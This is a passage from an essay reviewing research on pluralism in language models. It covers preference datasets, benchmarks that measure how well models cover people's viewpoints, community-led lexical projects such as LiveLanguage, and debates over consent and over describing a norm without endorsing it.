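| Raters' own words | A comment on each conversation | Reasons for 44% of choices |

In Community Alignment, paid annotators wrote many of the prompts, but they chose among four answers written by models and did not write any themselves. PRISM comes closer to asking about missing concepts, because its comment form included the question "What (if anything) was missing?" The replies averaged 29 words. But all the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to explain, for example, what family members owe one another.

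Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment after finding that models' answers were too similar for raters to express their preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, showing each person 20 everyday requests with four possible answers. The answers differed in how much they reflected traditional, secular, security-focused or self-expressive values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

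The usual way to get several answers for raters is to run a model several times. On average, only 15% of the resulting sets of four contained a traditional answer. Asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised the figure to 60%. Models trained to favor particular values hardly changed when the training used the usual kind of answers, even when those answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on the more varied answers usually expressed the chosen value better than the original model did, winning about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

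Zhang and colleagues conclude that models know about these values but don't express them by default. The experiment supports this, although GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. But asking a model for variety can only bring out concepts it has learned, and "traditional" is a broad category. Answer B in the example above would probably count as traditional, so a set containing A and B would look diverse without mentioning the youngest child's obligation.

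### Measuring pluralism

The most direct measure of Overton pluralism starts with views that people write themselves. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each of them three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and family. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5:

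coverage = viewpoints the answer covers ÷ all viewpoints found

The gun control question produced six viewpoints, so an answer covering two of them would score 0.33. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models included it, the score rose only to 0.687, so about 31% of the viewpoints on a typical question appeared in no model's answer.

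Those viewpoints would be a good place to look for missing concepts, but the study doesn't show that the models lacked any. Each model gave only one answer per question, and the researchers didn't ask it about the views it had left out. The sample was also too small to detect minority concepts. Only about 60 people answered each question, so a community that makes up 1% of the population would usually have had at most one member among them.

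*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 Reddit discussions instead. The study broke comments into single claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own opinion. Someone who mentions that they favor a care home may therefore hear less about the alternatives. Reddit provides many more voices than a survey, but a peer reviewer pointed out that its users are disproportionately male.

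*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5, when writing as different personas, brought up 98% of the topics that human book reviewers did. All the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives. We would expect this if models had learned what people talk about but not how they see it.

All these measures sort people's answers into views or claims. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) instead turns every text into a list of numbers and checks how many human texts have a model's text close by. On three creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction, five small open models covered between 35% and 47% of the human texts on average. An equally large sample of other people's texts covered about 89%. The models did worst on unusual texts, such as stories with characters from outside the Harry Potter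 books.

A measure like this could in principle detect an idea that no researcher had thought to list, but that depends on the program that produces the numbers. If the program had never learned about the youngest child's obligation, it might give an answer that mentions the obligation almost the same numbers as answer B, and the measure would then count the obligation as covered.

None of these studies tests for missing concepts. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) has models count and match opinions in debates, which shows whether they can recognize a view that someone else has stated. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study of Overton pluralism within a particular country or subgroup. So there is apparently no measure of how well models cover the range of views among, say, Nigerians or autistic people.

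A test for missing concepts could start from views that people wrote but no model covered. Researchers would ask each model to explain each view, apply it to a new case, and use it after a hint about the user's background. Members of the community would then judge the results. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, argue that researchers should repeat such evaluations as people's interpretations change, since a fixed list of correct answers soon goes out of date.

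### Choosing a remedy

Such a test would help developers choose a remedy. If a model can't work out who should care for the mother even when the user names the community, it probably lacks the concept and needs new text. The results for Kalamang suggest that examples of people using the concept would help more than a definition. If the tokenizer splits the community's word for the obligation, giving the word its own token might reduce the number of examples needed.

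If the model asks about the youngest child as soon as the user mentions the community, collecting more text would waste the community's time. The developer should instead change the model's default behavior, for example by training it to ask about the user's family, showing raters more varied answers, or using steering vectors.

The hardest case is a model that can state the rule but describes the youngest child as a victim of a quaint custom. Falbo's argument suggests that more text from the community may not be enough, because distortion depends partly on who has the authority to say what a good description is. Members of the community could write the instructions that raters follow, judge the answers about themselves, and demand corrections. Lockwood (2026) similarly argues in *Equity Bias* that developers should make clear whose knowledge a system encodes and who can contest it, but does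 not report testing the idea.

*Plurification in/of language technology* (Koch and Giunchiglia, 2026) argues that adding examples of other cultures will never be enough, and that communities also need a say in how developers build and govern the technology. The claim is probably too strong for concepts that a model has but doesn't use, since a better prompt can sometimes bring those out. It is more plausible for concepts that the model distorts, because a developer choosing the examples may choose ones that fit an outsider's view.

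### LiveLanguage

Some projects already give communities this kind of control. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) describes LiveLanguage, which helps communities build dictionaries that computers can use. A local institution, such as a university or language center, decides what the project is for. If it wants to teach an Alpine minority language to children, for example, it will start with basic vocabulary. LiveLanguage provides software and advice. The community owns the results and chooses whether to share them.

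Shared results go into a database called the Universal Knowledge Core. Unlike databases based on an English list of meanings, it can record lexical gaps and store a concept that exists in only one language. Bella and colleagues tested how well several databases could represent links between words for 32 concepts that are hard to translate. One built around English could represent 68% of the links for English but only about half for Asian languages. The structure of the Universal Knowledge Core could represent the links equally well for all the languages tested.

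By early 2024 the database had 1.9 million words from over 2,100 languages and recorded about 39,000 lexical gaps. Projects had extended its dictionaries for Scottish Gaelic, Mongolian and languages of India, and other projects were working on Javanese and Setswana. The team had expanded its list of kinship concepts from a few dozen, mostly relevant to English, to more than 250.

Nearly all of the gaps, over 38,000, come from the work on kinship. That work relied partly on anthropologists' records, so communities played less of a leading role in identifying these gaps than the project's principles suggest. Only 7% of the dictionaries have more than 1,000 words, and the shared list of concepts still reflects its origins in an English database, as Bella and colleagues acknowledge.

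They also did not test whether the database improves a language model. The database could help a model produce the right word for an aunt or a kind of rice, but a dictionary entry is less likely to teach it when a family would invoke an obligation or how family members would argue about it.

Bella and colleagues also point to Masakhane, a project in which people from African language communities take part in research on translating their languages and judge the results themselves. *Global PIQA* and Queerbot gave speakers and community members similar roles, though researchers ran both projects. *Global PIQA* is the clearest sign of what this can achieve, because the questions Lingala speakers wrote exposed gaps that translated questions had missed.

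### Disagreement within a community

Giving a community authority over its own description assumes that its members agree. Some youngest children may resent having to give up a job in the city, and their wives may do most of the caring. If the developer consults only the elders, the model may learn a version of the obligation that suits them. *Hidden Consensus* likewise warns against treating "Malaysian users" as if they had a single set of preferences.

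Wu and Bodhwani show how an average can hide such a conflict. Suppose 80% of the old and 20% of the young support the obligation, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reversed these figures would still match the community's overall 50–50 split. Surveying smaller groups would reveal the mistake, but the samples soon become too small. Dividing 1,000 people by two sexes, five age groups and five religions would leave an average of 20 people in each group.

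Disagreement within a community is a good reason not to let one answer stand for everyone in it, but it doesn't count against teaching the model the concept. A daughter-in-law who thinks a family obligation is unfair needs the model to represent it accurately just as much as an elder who defends it. If she asks for help with a letter to her husband's family and the model treats the dispute as one about who has a spare room, the letter won't address the obligation.

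### Communities that would rather not share

Some communities may not want a model to have their concepts. If a chatbot had explained to anyone who asked how Alice Walker's parents talked about white people, that talk would have lost some of its value. Koch and Giunchiglia describe a more common worry, that technology projects treat communities only as sources of data and give them little in return.

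LiveLanguage lets communities choose whether to share, although Bella and colleagues don't report any community that declined. Ownership may offer little protection once a community has published its dictionary, because crawlers may copy it. It is also unclear who can consent for a whole community, since one member can post a story online that the others would have kept private.

Developers can make it easier for a community to withdraw its material by keeping it in a separate collection that the model looks up, as Queerbot does. The community can then delete an entry, which is much easier than removing something from a trained model's weights. A measure of pluralism should also allow for gaps that a community wants. Otherwise, developers could raise their scores by collecting knowledge that people had asked them to leave alone.

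### Describing a norm and endorsing it

A further objection is that pluralism would make models endorse harmful norms. If a community expects its youngest daughter to leave school and care for her parents, a model that learned the obligation might tell her to do so. But supporters of pluralism don't accept every norm. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude unsafe answers and to refuse to steer a model toward perspectives such as hate speech. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences, but acknowledges that leading pluralist frameworks recognize the need for such limits.

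Someone still has to set the limits, and a developer could easily mistake an unfamiliar obligation for a harmful one. But a model can describe a norm without recommending it. It can explain to the daughter why her family may expect this of her, and mention that others in her community disagree and that she may have a legal right to stay in school. She would probably find this more useful than advice from a model whose training data never mentioned the obligation.

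Some forms of pluralism make it easier than others for a model to describe a view without endorsing it. An Overton-pluralistic answer can attribute each view to the people who hold it. A steered model speaks from within a perspective, so its answer may sound like an endorsement unless the user remembers asking for that perspective. Distributional pluralism makes the distinction hardest to keep, because the model gives one view at a time as if it were its own. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such a model would express a harmful opinion as often as the population does. If 30% of a country believed in the youngest child's obligation, the model would recommend it to 30% of the people who asked, whatever their own families believed.
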